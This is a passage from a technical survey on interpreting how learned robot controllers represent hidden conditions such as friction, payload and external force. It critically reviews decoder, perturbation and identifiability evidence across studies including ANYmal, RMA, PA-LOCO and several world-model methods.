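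An engineer could measure how the estimated disturbance affects a command by solving the same planning problem again with w set to zero, keeping the drone's position, speed and other inputs unchanged, and comparing the first command from each solution. AWaVO's curves lack this kind of intervention. The test would need no new flights, since the planner could run it on logged data.

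## A walking robot without cameras, and what can be decoded from its network

ConsDRED-SMPC has a designated place for its disturbance estimate, so an engineer knows where to find it. Many learned controllers have no such place. If a walking robot's policy adjusts to slippery ground, the information about friction is somewhere among hundreds of activations, and someone has to look for it by training a decoder.

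*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 44 kilograms. The controller used no cameras. It received joint angles, joint velocities and the motion of the body, so ground shape, friction and outside forces were hidden from it. It walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, although it had trained only on rigid ground in simulation. It also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, without a failure. The evidence about what the network represents is much weaker than the evidence that it walks well.

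### A teacher that knows the ground

A network given a 0.4-second history of sensor readings never learned to balance and walk when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two policies in sequence, a method known as teacher-student training.

The teacher learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, with access to *privileged information*, meaning simulator data that the real robot can't measure. It consisted of 71 numbers, including the ground height at nine points around each foot, the slope under each foot, contacts and contact forces, friction, and any external force on the body. An encoder network compressed them into a code of 64 numbers, l̄. Further layers used this code and the ordinary sensor readings to compute an action, ā, which adjusted the rhythm of the legs and the target positions of the feet.

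The student received only what the real robot can sense. It computed its own code, l, from the last 100 readings, which cover two seconds, and passed it with the current readings to final layers copied from the teacher. Its training minimised

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

so the student had to match both the teacher's action and the teacher's code. The student controlled the simulated robot during this training, and the teacher supplied the right answer for every situation the student got into. That way the student also learned to recover from its own mistakes.

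The student can match the code only as far as its history contains information about the ground, and a robot without cameras can't detect a step before touching it. Even after the front legs had climbed a step, controllers with short histories often failed when the hind legs reached it. Under a sideways force of 50 newtons for five seconds, the controller with a history of 100 readings strayed 35.5% less from its course than one with a single reading. A student trained without the second term of the loss did about as well on slopes and under pushes but worse on steps.

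Robot builders still train controllers this way. In *GM-Loco* (2026), which is about humanoid robots on loose ground such as sand, the student also copies the teacher's actions and terrain code.

### What the decoder recovered

After training, Lee and colleagues held the student fixed and trained a decoder to predict the privileged information from the student's code and current readings. The decoder had one hidden layer of 196 units. It classified contacts as present or absent, and for each other quantity y it gave an estimate m and an uncertainty σ, with the penalty

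(m − y)² / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term penalizes errors more when σ is small, and the second penalizes a large σ. The best σ is therefore about as large as the typical error.

In one test, the robot's left front foot hit a step 16.8 centimetres high. The robot normally lifted that foot only 12.9 centimetres. The decoded ground height ahead of the front legs and its uncertainty both rose, and the decoded surface direction correctly indicated a collision with something vertical. The robot then lifted the foot up to 22.5 centimetres and got over the step. The uncertainty about the terrain stayed high afterwards, which Lee and colleagues interpret as an expectation of rough ground.

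On a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. The delay matches the length of the policy's history, so the estimate may have recovered only when the last slip dropped out of it. When the robot carried a 10-kilogram payload, which it had never done in simulation, the decoder indicated a downward force on the body. In dense vegetation, it indicated a force against the direction of travel.

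These examples are plausible, but the paper presents them as snapshots and curves without accuracy scores, and nobody measured the true friction or force in the outdoor and payload tests. Lee and colleagues still call the decoding a strong indicator that the policy builds an internal representation of its environment and "uses it for decision making".

The decoder's results are better evidence that the student's code contains this information than that the policy uses it. Its presence is largely unsurprising, because the training loss pushed the student's code towards one that the teacher computed from exactly this information. The decoder also received the current joint readings, so it may have predicted some contacts without the code.

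In this network, the robot's history can affect its action only through the code, apart from a few very recent values included in the current readings. Since longer histories improve the walking, the policy must use the code for something. But the decoder can't establish whether the policy uses the friction, the terrain shape, the external force or some mixture that has no simple name.

### Which past readings affect the next step

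Lee and colleagues also computed a saliency map, which measures how sensitive an action is to each input. They chose the commanded height of a foot, z, and for each past time step i they added up the sensitivities to all 60 sensor channels:

M_i = Σ_j |∂z / ∂H_ij|

where H_ij is the reading of channel j at time i. The foot hit the step at about 2.1 seconds. At 3.4 seconds, with the robot still climbing, the foot-height command remained sensitive to readings from the collision, especially those from the joints of the leg that had hit the step.

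The gradient map comes closer than the decoder to showing what the policy uses, because it concerns the action. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one reading, and without the collision many readings would have differed at once by large amounts. Retraining the policy without a sensor is a stricter test of that sensor's importance. The map also doesn't show that the network turned the collision into an estimate of the terrain. A simple reflex, such as lifting the feet higher for two seconds after any jolt to the leg, could produce the same map.

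### Controls for a decoder

A powerful decoder can compute a factor that the policy never computed. Suppose a network's memory contains the torque and the speed of a joint. Motor power is the product of the two, so a decoder with a hidden layer could predict power accurately even if the policy never multiplied them. A linear decoder, which can only take a weighted sum of activations, could not do this in general. A high score from a linear decoder is therefore better evidence that the network itself computed the factor, though a low score may only mean that the network stores the factor in a nonlinear form.

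As another control, researchers feed the same sensor readings to an untrained network with random weights, train a new decoder of the same kind on its activations, and compare the score with the one from the trained network. A random recurrent network still mixes and retains some of its inputs, so the decoder's score there comes from those inputs and the decoder's own power. Only the difference between the two scores can be due to what the policy learned. Decoding from the raw sensor readings serves a similar purpose.

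Neither control shows that the policy uses what it has learned to represent. For example, a network could have two activations, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ equals the friction of the ground and the action is a = 2h₁. A linear decoder would recover friction perfectly from h₂, even though the action doesn't depend on h₂.

To test for use, one can edit the activations along the decoded direction. If a linear decoder predicts the factor as ŷ = w·h + b, the smallest change that makes it output a chosen value y* is

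h′ = h + (y* − ŷ) · w / ‖w‖²

The next step is to run the rest of the policy on h′ instead of h, with the same sensor readings, and compare the actions. In the example, w is (0, 1), the edit changes only h₂, and the action stays the same. Edits of the same size in random directions give a baseline, because a large enough change to any network may disturb its output.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both equal friction and the action is still 2h₁. The policy now responds to friction, but if the decoder puts all its weight on h₂, the edit will change only h₂ and leave the action the same. The policy may not use the direction that best predicts a factor, so one would want to try several decoders before concluding that the policy ignores the factor.

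### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much the untrained control matters. The researchers trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch and knew only the goal and their own position and heading, so walls and furniture were hidden from them. They were rewarded for progress towards the goal and were not trained to reconstruct a map, whereas ANYmal's student was trained to copy a terrain code.

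In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts, often by following walls. Their path efficiency, a score that counts failures as zero and compares each successful path with the shortest one, was 62.9%. A linear decoder on the agents' memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, or 96% using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. The agents had no collision sensor, but collisions are fairly simple to infer because a forward move that barely changes the position is a strong clue.

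Decoding a floor plan is harder. Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger, nonlinear decoder to predict which places near the agent's path were free to walk through. They scored its predictions by dividing the area that both the predicted and true maps mark by the area that either marks. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths. The decoder was equally powerful for both, so the 20-point difference is good evidence that learning to navigate put information about the layout into memory.

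The same test gave a different result for agents with a depth camera, whose overlap score of 40.1% was below the untrained network's 42.9%. Without that control, the 40.1% would have looked like a success because it was higher than the blind agents' score, although the houses were different. The trained agents did better than the untrained network on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space, by 61.8% to 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the evidence for maps in sighted agents is inconclusive.

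To test whether the memory is useful for navigation, the researchers gave a second agent the memory that the first agent had at the end of its trip, and started it from the same place as the first. The second agent cut out detours and crossed areas that the first had not visited, and its path efficiency was 85.0%. Some of the gain over the first agent's 62.9% comes from leaving out trips on which the first agent failed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and path efficiency was 13 points higher with the first agent's memory than with either of these.

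The transplant shows that the memory contains information that can guide actions. It doesn't fully show that the first agent used a map, because the second agent was trained to use such memories and so resembles a decoder whose output is a route. Evidence about the first agent comes from limiting its memory to the most recent steps. With a memory of one step, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving as the memory grew to about 1,000 steps. The agent therefore uses old information, but this experiment doesn't show whether that information is about the walls or only about its own past positions.

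### Decoders on newer policies

The quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues, which has only 2,084 parameters, contains the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio in its memory. It learned by imitating the actions of 1,000 teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning to fly one particular simulated drone. This avoids one of the problems with the ANYmal decoder, because the policy had no internal encoding to copy from its teachers, and the ratio got into its memory only through learning to act like the right teacher.

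*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a humanoid that climbs stairs without cameras, using linear decoders at several depths of its network. While the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, a separate output also had to reconstruct the robot's next velocity, its next sensor readings and a height map of the ground from the policy's memory. The finished robot does not use this output, whereas some other controllers feed the policy an estimate of hidden conditions through a dedicated variable.

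Pan and colleagues froze the policy and trained linear decoders on three successive layers, testing them in environments they had not been trained on. In the last layer before the action, they tried to decode both the true terrain and the network's own reconstruction of it:

| Quantity decoded from the last layer | R² for the true value | R² for the network's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ground height map | 0.54 | 0.92 |
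| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The right-hand column measures how much of the network's own estimate, including its errors, can be decoded from the last layer. The 0.54 measures how well the last layer reflects the actual ground. The true height map includes stairs that the robot has not touched yet, so no decoder could score close to 1.

Pan and colleagues point out that the reconstruction task does not directly train the last two layers, and they consider it important that terrain information persists there. But a layer can pass information along just because nothing removes it, and even a layer of random weights often preserves much of its input. Replacing the last two layers with random ones would show how much of the 0.54 needs an explanation. The sensor readings can also be decoded almost perfectly from the last layer, with an R²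 of 0.97. Because a robot on stairs has bent legs and a tilted body, a decoder applied to those readings alone might recover part of the terrain.

The humanoid study's best addition to the ANYmal work is a moment-by-moment comparison of the decoded terrain with the true terrain. When the robot's foot first hit a stair, the estimated slope rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. After 0.42 seconds, the estimate had overshot to more than 0.5. It moved towards the true value once the robot had a foot firmly on the first step, a second after the collision. An explanation of an action during that second would be wrong if it assumed that the policy had an accurate estimate of the stairs.

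Pan and colleagues also retrained the policy without the reconstruction tasks. Removing both the terrain and the robot-state reconstruction harmed learning more than removing either one alone, so learning to reconstruct hidden quantities evidently helps produce a good policy. It is still unknown whether the finished policy uses the terrain estimate to choose actions, because nobody altered that estimate in the last layers.

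### Describing neurons with decision trees

With a decoder, researchers choose a factor and look for it in the network. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022; not the group behind AWaVO) instead start with a neuron and look for a description of when it is active. They record the neuron's activation together with the state of the simulated world, and train a decision tree to predict the activation from the state. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "the thigh is behind this angle and the shin is moving faster than this speed".

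They tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. One neuron followed the phases of the stride, and its decision tree relied mainly on the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Another was most active when a foot touched down too early and the runner was about to trip or flip forward. The policy receives the joint angles and speeds in these rules as measurements, so the experiment concerns how the network organises its inputs, not whether it infers something hidden.

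Such descriptions are most useful if the representation is *disentangled*, with each neuron responsible for one thing. One of their scores, the mutual information gap, takes each rule and compares the neuron that carries the most information about it with the runner-up. Leaving out a correction for rules that overlap, the score for rule P is

( I[best neuron; P] − I[second-best neuron; P] ) / H[P]

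where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H is the entropy of the rule, the amount there is to know. If a rule has an entropy of 1 bit and the two neurons carry 0.6 and 0.2 bits about it, the gap is 0.4.

On HalfCheetah, a compact type of network called a neural circuit policy had the highest average gap, at 0.22, while five other designs scored between 0.15 and 0.19. It also needed about four rules per neuron, compared with nearly six for the others. All these gaps are low, so most rules were not tied to one neuron alone. Sparse autoencoders address the same problem by rewriting a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

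Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people choose the vocabulary of the rules in advance and that each rule covers only a single moment. If a neuron tracks something outside that vocabulary, its rule will misleadingly describe whatever in the vocabulary correlates with that thing. The neuron that is active during a stumble might trigger the recovery or only register the stumble. To find out which, one would have to hold its activation constant while the runner trips and see whether the runner still recovers.

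### Pushing the network as well as the robot

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) trained walking policies with a recurrent memory of 256 numbers for a simulated ANYmal robot. During steady walking, these numbers trace a loop once per stride, and most of their variation lies along a few directions, called principal components. At chosen moments, the researchers changed the memory directly by shifting it along one of these directions, then let the robot keep walking.

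The effect of shifting the network's memory depended on the direction and timing of the shift. A shift along the direction in which the memory was already moving changed the timing of the stride, as if the robot had skipped ahead or fallen behind. A shift at right angles to that movement had almost no effect. In either case, the memory returned to its usual loop in less than half a stride. This is causal evidence that some directions in the memory affect walking much more than others, so a decoder's success along a direction doesn't guarantee that the direction affects walking.

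They also set the memory to zero. Controllers that coped badly with physical pushes kept walking, which suggests that these controllers relied more on current sensor readings and less on memory. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses a harsher version of this test, setting the memory to zero before every action for 21 whole episodes. It also replaces one group of inputs at a time at 252 recorded moments and measures the largest change in any component of the action. Only the policy runs again, not the robot, so the body cannot compensate for the change.

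Resetting the whole memory can't show which information in it mattered. In a follow-up, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) fixed chosen neurons at their average activation and then pushed the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds. Without the push, a neuron involved only in recovering from a disturbance would seem useless. Their best policy, trained on rough terrain and with random pushes, recovered from 76.1% of pushes of three times the robot's body weight, while one trained on rough terrain alone recovered from 21.0%. By fixing neurons in this way, they identified some in the memory that contribute to recovery. However, the network's activity follows a loop during walking, and the average of a loop is a point in its middle, so fixing many neurons at once puts the network in a state that it doesn't pass through in normal walking.

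It is not known what, if anything, the perturbed directions and neurons represent about the environment. In their earlier study, Rush and colleagues suggest that the memory may encode the accelerations caused by a push, and they say that testing this would need a decoding analysis. The ANYmal study has a decoder but no perturbation experiment, so the two methods could be combined. A linear decoder for the push force would supply a direction in the memory, and shifting the memory along it while nobody touches the robot would show whether the legs brace as if the robot had been pushed.

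## Controllers with a dedicated variable for hidden conditions

A designer can reserve a variable for hidden conditions and feed it to the policy, instead of leaving them for a decoder to find. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed an early controller of this kind, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms and walks without cameras. Researchers still compare new methods with RMA.

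In simulation, 17 numbers describe the robot's conditions: the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network μ compresses these numbers, e, into a code of eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy then computes

a = π(x, z)

where x stands for the current sensor readings and the previous action, and a is a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.

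The real robot can't measure e, so a second network, the adaptation module, estimates z from the last half second of motion and commands. This is possible because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the load and the ground. The module learns in simulation by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its estimate. It trains on the situations that its own errors lead to, as in the teacher-student training of ANYmal.

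In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimated code, 76.2% with the true code and 52.1% without the adaptation module. The policy clearly uses the code, but we can't determine from these success rates what the code contains.

### A payload and an oily floor

Kumar and colleagues threw a 5-kilogram payload onto the robot's back mid-run and plotted two of the eight components of ẑ, the second and the seventh. Both jumped when the payload landed and stayed at their new values while the robot carried it. The body dipped and recovered, the knee torque settled at a higher level, and the steps returned roughly to their earlier rhythm. Kumar and colleagues conclude that ẑ continues to capture the presence of the payload.

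In another test, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. They plotted the first and fifth components, which changed when the robot began to slip and did not change back. They don't explain why they chose different components for the two tests or show how the second and seventh behaved on the oil. If those two also changed on the oil, they would be signs of trouble in general rather than of a payload.

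The lasting shift in ẑ is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some lasting change is likely whatever the components stand for. The adaptation module receives recent joint positions and commands, and both differ while the robot carries a load. A better test would feed ẑ recorded from a loaded robot to the policy of an unloaded one. If the unloaded robot's knee torque then rose, ẑ would be a cause of the extra torque. Kumar and colleagues report no such test.

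### Why a place in the controller does not supply a meaning

Training rewards the actions, and many different encoder outputs can lead to the same actions. Suppose one encoder outputs the payload p and the slipperiness s of the ground separately, and the policy uses the sum 2p + 3s. Another encoder might output z₁ = p + s and z₂ = p − s. A policy that computes 2.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ gets the same sum, so it takes the same actions and earns the same reward. In this second controller, a payload raises both components, while slippery ground raises z₁ and lowers z₂. An engineer who had plotted z₁ only during a payload test would call it the payload signal, and would then mistake slippery ground for a heavier payload.

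More generally, for any invertible function h, we can replace the encoder μ(e) with h(μ(e)) and the policy π(x, z) with π(x, h⁻¹(z)), and the robot will behave as before. Kumar and colleagues accept this, writing that the code need not be correct in a "ground truth" sense as long as it leads to the right action.

They also tried a readable alternative, in which the second network estimates the 17 physical conditions themselves. Its success rate was only 56.5%, partly because different conditions can have identical effects on what the robot senses and so can't be distinguished from its motion. Readability reduced performance here, though other controllers avoid much of that loss by estimating fewer quantities.

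A code may also omit information an engineer wants. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, distinguish two standards for a code Z that a network computes from observations O in a hidden context C. The code is *observation sufficient* if I(C; Z) = I(C; O), meaning it keeps all the information the observations contain about the context. It is *control sufficient* if some policy that uses Z earns as much reward as the best policy that is given C. If the same short steps are best on ice and wet paint, a control-sufficient code can have the same value on both, in which case no one could tell from the code which surface the robot was on. Gu and colleagues still describe the combination of encoder and policy as a "grey-box" design that retains interpretability. This seems to overstate the interpretability of a code that only has to be control sufficient.

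Codes estimated from motion can also contain more than the conditions designers specified. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) tested RMA on a simulated two-legged walker and obtained a return of 4,930 with the estimated code, against 3,389 with the code computed from the true parameters. It attributes the difference to passing events, such as a foot slipping, which a history of motion reflects but fixed parameters don't describe. It also trained its own encoder with joint damping held constant, and that encoder still arranged new damping values in order, apparently by how much they resisted motion. For such codes, "the legs are meeting more resistance" may be a more accurate reading than "the damping has risen".

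One can test what a code represents by transferring it to a different situation. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a robot tries to open doors with hidden mechanisms and adjusts a code after each failure. The experimenters reuse the code from one door on another with the same mechanism but a different appearance. A code that only recorded the first door's history would not help on the second. They also train a linear decoder to predict an object's centre of mass from the code. The decoded positions start near a common guess and move towards their true values over successive real attempts.

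### Separate codes for terrain, robot state and force

A controller can use several codes to avoid mixing everything into one. *PA-LOCO* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the teacher policy of a four-legged Go1 robot three encoders. One receives the external force over the last ten time steps, another 187 terrain heights, and the third information about the robot, including its velocity, mass, friction and foot contacts. The student policy, which runs on the real robot, has a single encoder that reproduces all three codes from one second of sensor readings.

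With this design, the robot stayed up in nine of ten trials when a 4.6-kilogram weight on a pendulum swung into its side, compared with three of seven for a policy without force codes. A version with a single encoder for all the privileged information was too unstable to measure. Xiao and colleagues attribute this instability to mixing force with other information. They may be right, but RMA walks well with a single encoder, so using one doesn't always make a robot unstable.

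Three experiments test what the codes contain. In the first, the experimenters kicked the real robot from the front as it walked at one metre per second. The three components of the force code were near zero before the kick, changed sharply, and returned to zero once the robot had recovered. The real robot can't measure force, so these values must come from the student's encoder. The result is encouraging because the code stayed near zero when nothing pushed the robot, but one kick isn't enough to show how well the code measures force.

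In the second experiment, a simulated robot walked against a constant backward force of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 newtons. Xiao and colleagues plotted the combined codes with t-SNE, a method that shows points with many coordinates in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The codes formed a separate group for each force. They were computed with the teacher's encoders, which receive the true force as an input and so can easily produce a different code for each one. The groups are therefore weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion, that the student is aware of the push, than similar groups in the student's own codes would be.

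The last experiment applied 20 newtons from the front, back, left and right, and correlated each direction with each component of the force code. Forward pushes correlated positively with all three components and backward pushes negatively, and left and right pushes also had correlations of opposite sign. The force code therefore distinguishes directions through combinations of its components, with no single component representing "forward".

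Some components of the state code also correlated with the push direction. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the push changing the robot's velocity and foot contact, which are both inputs to the state encoder. Separate encoders therefore don't fully separate information about the push from information about the robot's state. If an engineer set the force code to zero to measure how much the push affected an action, the policy would still receive some information about the push through the state code, and the measurement would underestimate the push's effect.

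### When a controller erases the evidence

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compensate for unexpected torques on a six-joint robot arm. A conventional controller plans the arm's torques, and a disturbance observer estimates the unexpected ones by comparing the measured motion with the commands. A filter in the observer blocks changes faster than about 1.8 cycles per second. A learned policy corrects for whatever the observer misses.

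A separate network receives one second of history and outputs a 16-number code z and an estimate of the disturbance at each joint. The code is supposed to represent the *regime*, meaning the kind and strength of the disturbance. The policy receives both outputs.

Earlier walking controllers learned such codes without labels, by matching the recent history with the next observation. That can work for a walking robot because slippery ground changes where the robot is a moment later. But if d is the disturbance and d̂ is the controller's compensation, the arm's next position and velocity depend only on the remainder, d − d̂. If two arms trace the same circle and one holds a 2-kilogram weight, perfect compensation keeps their positions identical at every moment, so a network that learns to predict the next position will represent the phase of the circle rather than the weight.

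When a good controller compensates for a disturbance, the evidence of it shows up in the commands instead of the motion. The arm with the weight needs more torque, and this controller's observations include the last torque command and the observer's output. In the experiment, though, the codes from the network trained on next observations did not reflect this evidence. They formed many small groups that did not correspond to payload, friction or vibration, and the codes for the undisturbed condition were scattered among the others.

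Kim and colleagues fixed this with eight labels from the simulator: the amplitude and frequency of vibrations at each of three joints, the payload and the friction. Their *regime loss* has two parts. The first sorts codes into up to 32 groups and trains the network that receives the history to pick the same group as a network that receives the labels. The second trains a small additional network to recover the eight labels from z. Its penalty is much like that of the ANYmal decoder, but here the training also shapes the code itself.

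With the regime loss, the undisturbed condition occupied its own region of a t-SNE plot, payload varied smoothly across the plot, and friction formed bands. This is a large improvement over the version without labels, but that version also had a different training target, so the comparison can't rule out that some other label-free objective would work. The plots come without accuracy scores, and we should expect a network trained to encode eight labels to encode them.

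On the real arm, the complete controller reduced the average tracking error on a circle from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres. It also reduced the error by 38% when the arm's base shook, which had never happened in training. Labels make a code readable only for conditions that someone anticipated. None of the eight labels covers a shaking base, so an engineer using them to read the code would probably find some mixture of joint vibration and payload.

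Even a correct code may have no influence at a given moment. To guarantee stability, the controller limits the learned torque according to the tracking error, and sets it to zero when the error is below a small threshold. Below that threshold, the code could change from "no load" to "heavy load" without affecting the command, so an explanation based on the code alone would be wrong.

### Estimating forces instead of conditions

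Saj, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, use a variable defined from the start as the external forces and moments (turning effects) on the quadrotor. They first trained a policy in simulation that received the true values. They then replaced these with estimates from a recurrent network, which takes in past motion, past actions and the signals sent to the four motors, and outputs three forces and three moments. The motor signals matter because the motors lag behind the higher-level commands by an amount that can't be determined from the commands themselves. The policy receives an average of the last 32 estimates.

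Estimating six forces and moments is easier than estimating 17 conditions, because the network doesn't have to separate causes that have the same effect. For the same reason, the estimate explains less. An extra weight and sinking air both push a hovering drone downward, and the estimate is the same in both cases. The explanation "It increased thrust because of a downward force" may be true, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the payload has shifted.

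In tests with added mass, lopsided payloads and swinging loads on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, the controller followed its path more precisely than the baselines. The transfer from simulation required a linear calibration based on a few seconds of flight. Interpreting the estimates as forces on the real drone would require the same calibration.

### What data can determine about a hidden factor

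Physical labels settle what a variable means, but they require a simulator that knows the answer. The theory of *identifiability* asks how much observations alone can settle. Take two models that assign the same probabilities to everything a robot could observe. If their hidden factors c and ĉ must then be related by ĉ = h(c), with h from some class of functions, the factors are identifiable up to that class. In the most useful case short of exact recovery, the data determine the factors up to relabelling and rescaling. Weaker results leave more freedom, as codes for a wind w and a payload m illustrate:

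| Identifiable up to | A code that the data could not rule out |
|---|---|
| Any invertible function | (w + m², m) |
| Affine functions (weighted sums plus constants) | (2w + m, w − m + 3) |
| Reordering, and an invertible function of each factor | (m³, −w) |
| Reordering and rescaling | (2m, −3w) |

In the last two rows, each component depends on one factor, so a single test with a known payload would show which component represents payload. RMA's payload test would then have been a sound way to identify what the second or seventh component represents. The same test could mislead in the first two rows.

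In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) prove a result of the weakest kind, that four consecutive observations, one of them a step in the future, determine a changing hidden factor, such as wind, up to an invertible function. They point out that a policy loses nothing, because it can undo the function internally. However, an engineer reading the controller's variable for the factor can't do this without knowing the function. With a single factor and a continuous function, the variable would at least always rise or always fall as the wind increased. With several factors, it could mix them in any reversible way.

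The theorem has three assumptions. The future must depend only on the present state, action and hidden factor. Different conditions must produce different distributions of nearby observations. And for any two values of the hidden factor, the quantity

k = p(x | x′, c) · p(x̄ | x̄′, c) / [ p(x̄ | x′, c) · p(x | x̄′, c) ]

must differ for some choice of two present observations, x and x̄, and two previous ones, x′ and x̄′.

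Feng and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but the third excludes the simplest model of wind. Suppose a drone's next position equals its present position plus a push c from the wind plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Working out the densities gives

k = exp[ (x − x̄)(x′ − x̄′) / σ² ]

and c has cancelled. Every wind strength gives the same k, so the theorem doesn't apply. It needs a wind whose effect depends on the drone's state, for example because a tilted drone catches more of it, or noise that isn't Gaussian. Feng and colleagues report that the assumption held in simulated robots with changing wind, where the effect of a push probably does depend on the robot's posture.

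Stronger results need stronger assumptions. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies systems that switch between regimes. If the observations are an invertible function of the hidden variables, the data determine those variables up to an affine function. Further assumptions about how the regimes differ reduce the remaining ambiguity to reordering and rescaling. *IADD-TR* (2026) achieves the result in the third row of the table. It assumes a particular model of how actions affect the hidden factors, data that include cases with no action, and enough variety in the states and actions.

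Even when the data are varied, a component can change meaning from one situation to another. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) examines hidden action labels in recorded demonstrations. Sufficiently diverse demonstrators make the labels identifiable at each observation, but the order of the labels may differ between observations. A single order across all observations also requires continuity over a connected range of them. For a drone, the equivalent failure would be a component that represents wind near the ground and payload higher up.

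None of this theory covers RMA, PA-LOCO or the robot arm. RMA's code has no guarantee beyond being useful for control. PA-LOCO's training ties each block of numbers to a kind of information, but doesn't constrain what the individual numbers within a block represent. The arm and the quadrotor rely on labels, so their variables can match the labelled conditions only as well as recent motion reveals those conditions. Kim and colleagues note, for instance, that friction is barely observable while the joints move slowly. When researchers train a code to have separate components without labels or a theorem, they have less basis for saying what each component represents. *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) compared the components of such a code with a simulated walker's body positions and concluded that they probably don't correspond one to one, because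 the learned mapping is arbitrary.

### Factors defined by the rewards they predict

Instead of physical labels, a method can use rewards to separate factors. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to two Atari games, whose rewards come from several sources. In Gopher, for example, the player earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. The factors are parts of a visible screen, so nothing is truly hidden. The method learns one mask per reward source, which keeps some features of the screen and blocks the rest, and it asks three things of the masks:

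- *Sufficiency*: the features that a mask keeps contain all the information needed to predict its reward. A stricter version requires them to be enough for choosing the action.
- *Sparsity*: each mask keeps as little as possible.
- *Orthogonality*: different masks share as little information as possible.

In the variant called R-Mask, the masks learn to predict rewards. Lu and colleagues found that the agent made the same choice from the masked features as from the full screen 84.6% of the time in Gopher but only 65.8% in MsPacman. Without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, agreement in MsPacman was 88.2%, so the requirements that make the masks easier to read also made them less faithful in that game. This is probably because rewards in MsPacman depend on each other, since ghosts are worth points only after the player has eaten an energy pill. The toy drone's response to wind near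 an obstacle has the same structure, and a method that forces its factors apart could not represent the interaction.

Lu and colleagues call their approach intrinsic, which fits their Q-Mask variant but doesn't fit R-Mask well. Q-Mask's agent computes the value of its actions from the masked features alone, while a third of the R-Mask agent's choices in MsPacman would change if it had to act on the explanation. Q-Mask scored 19.8 in MsPacman, against 29.9 without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements. Its masks also looked worse to the researchers, who suspect that the agent linked its rewards to changes in the displayed score. If the agent did use the displayed score, a mask that includes it accurately explains the agent's behavior, even though that behavior is undesirable.

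The method would be difficult to apply to a walking robot. The reward for such a robot often has many terms, but they concern speed, effort and smoothness. A payload and slippery ground each affect all three, so masks tied to reward terms would not separate the two conditions.

### Disturbance as uncertainty in a world model

A *world model* is a network that predicts how a scene will change after each possible action, usually in a learned code rather than physical units. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) considers a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg safely or flip it, depending on the egg's weight and how oily the spatula is. The robot's model has no variable for oil, so the oil's effect appears only as a spread in the predicted next codes.

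LUCID searches the possible outcomes for the worst one that is still plausible, and chooses an action that works even then. It counts an outcome as plausible if it stays within a certain distance of the model's prediction and resembles the codes seen in training. Held-out data determine both limits. On a real robot arm, a safety filter based on LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

LUCID could support an explanation such as "the robot slowed down because the egg might have flipped". This identifies a possible bad outcome, which may be what a user wants, but not its cause, because oil and weight can produce the same outcome. The spread also grows when the model has learned a situation badly, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the spread of rewards in AWaVO's critic.

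*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a world model into four groups by whether the agent can control them and whether they matter for reward. Wind would share a group with every other factor that matters for reward but can't be controlled. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and the model is trained to predict reward from the two reward-relevant groups. When the researchers changed only the background of a scene, most of the resulting change was in the two groups that don't matter for reward. The average planning score on familiar tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199, where 1 is expert play.

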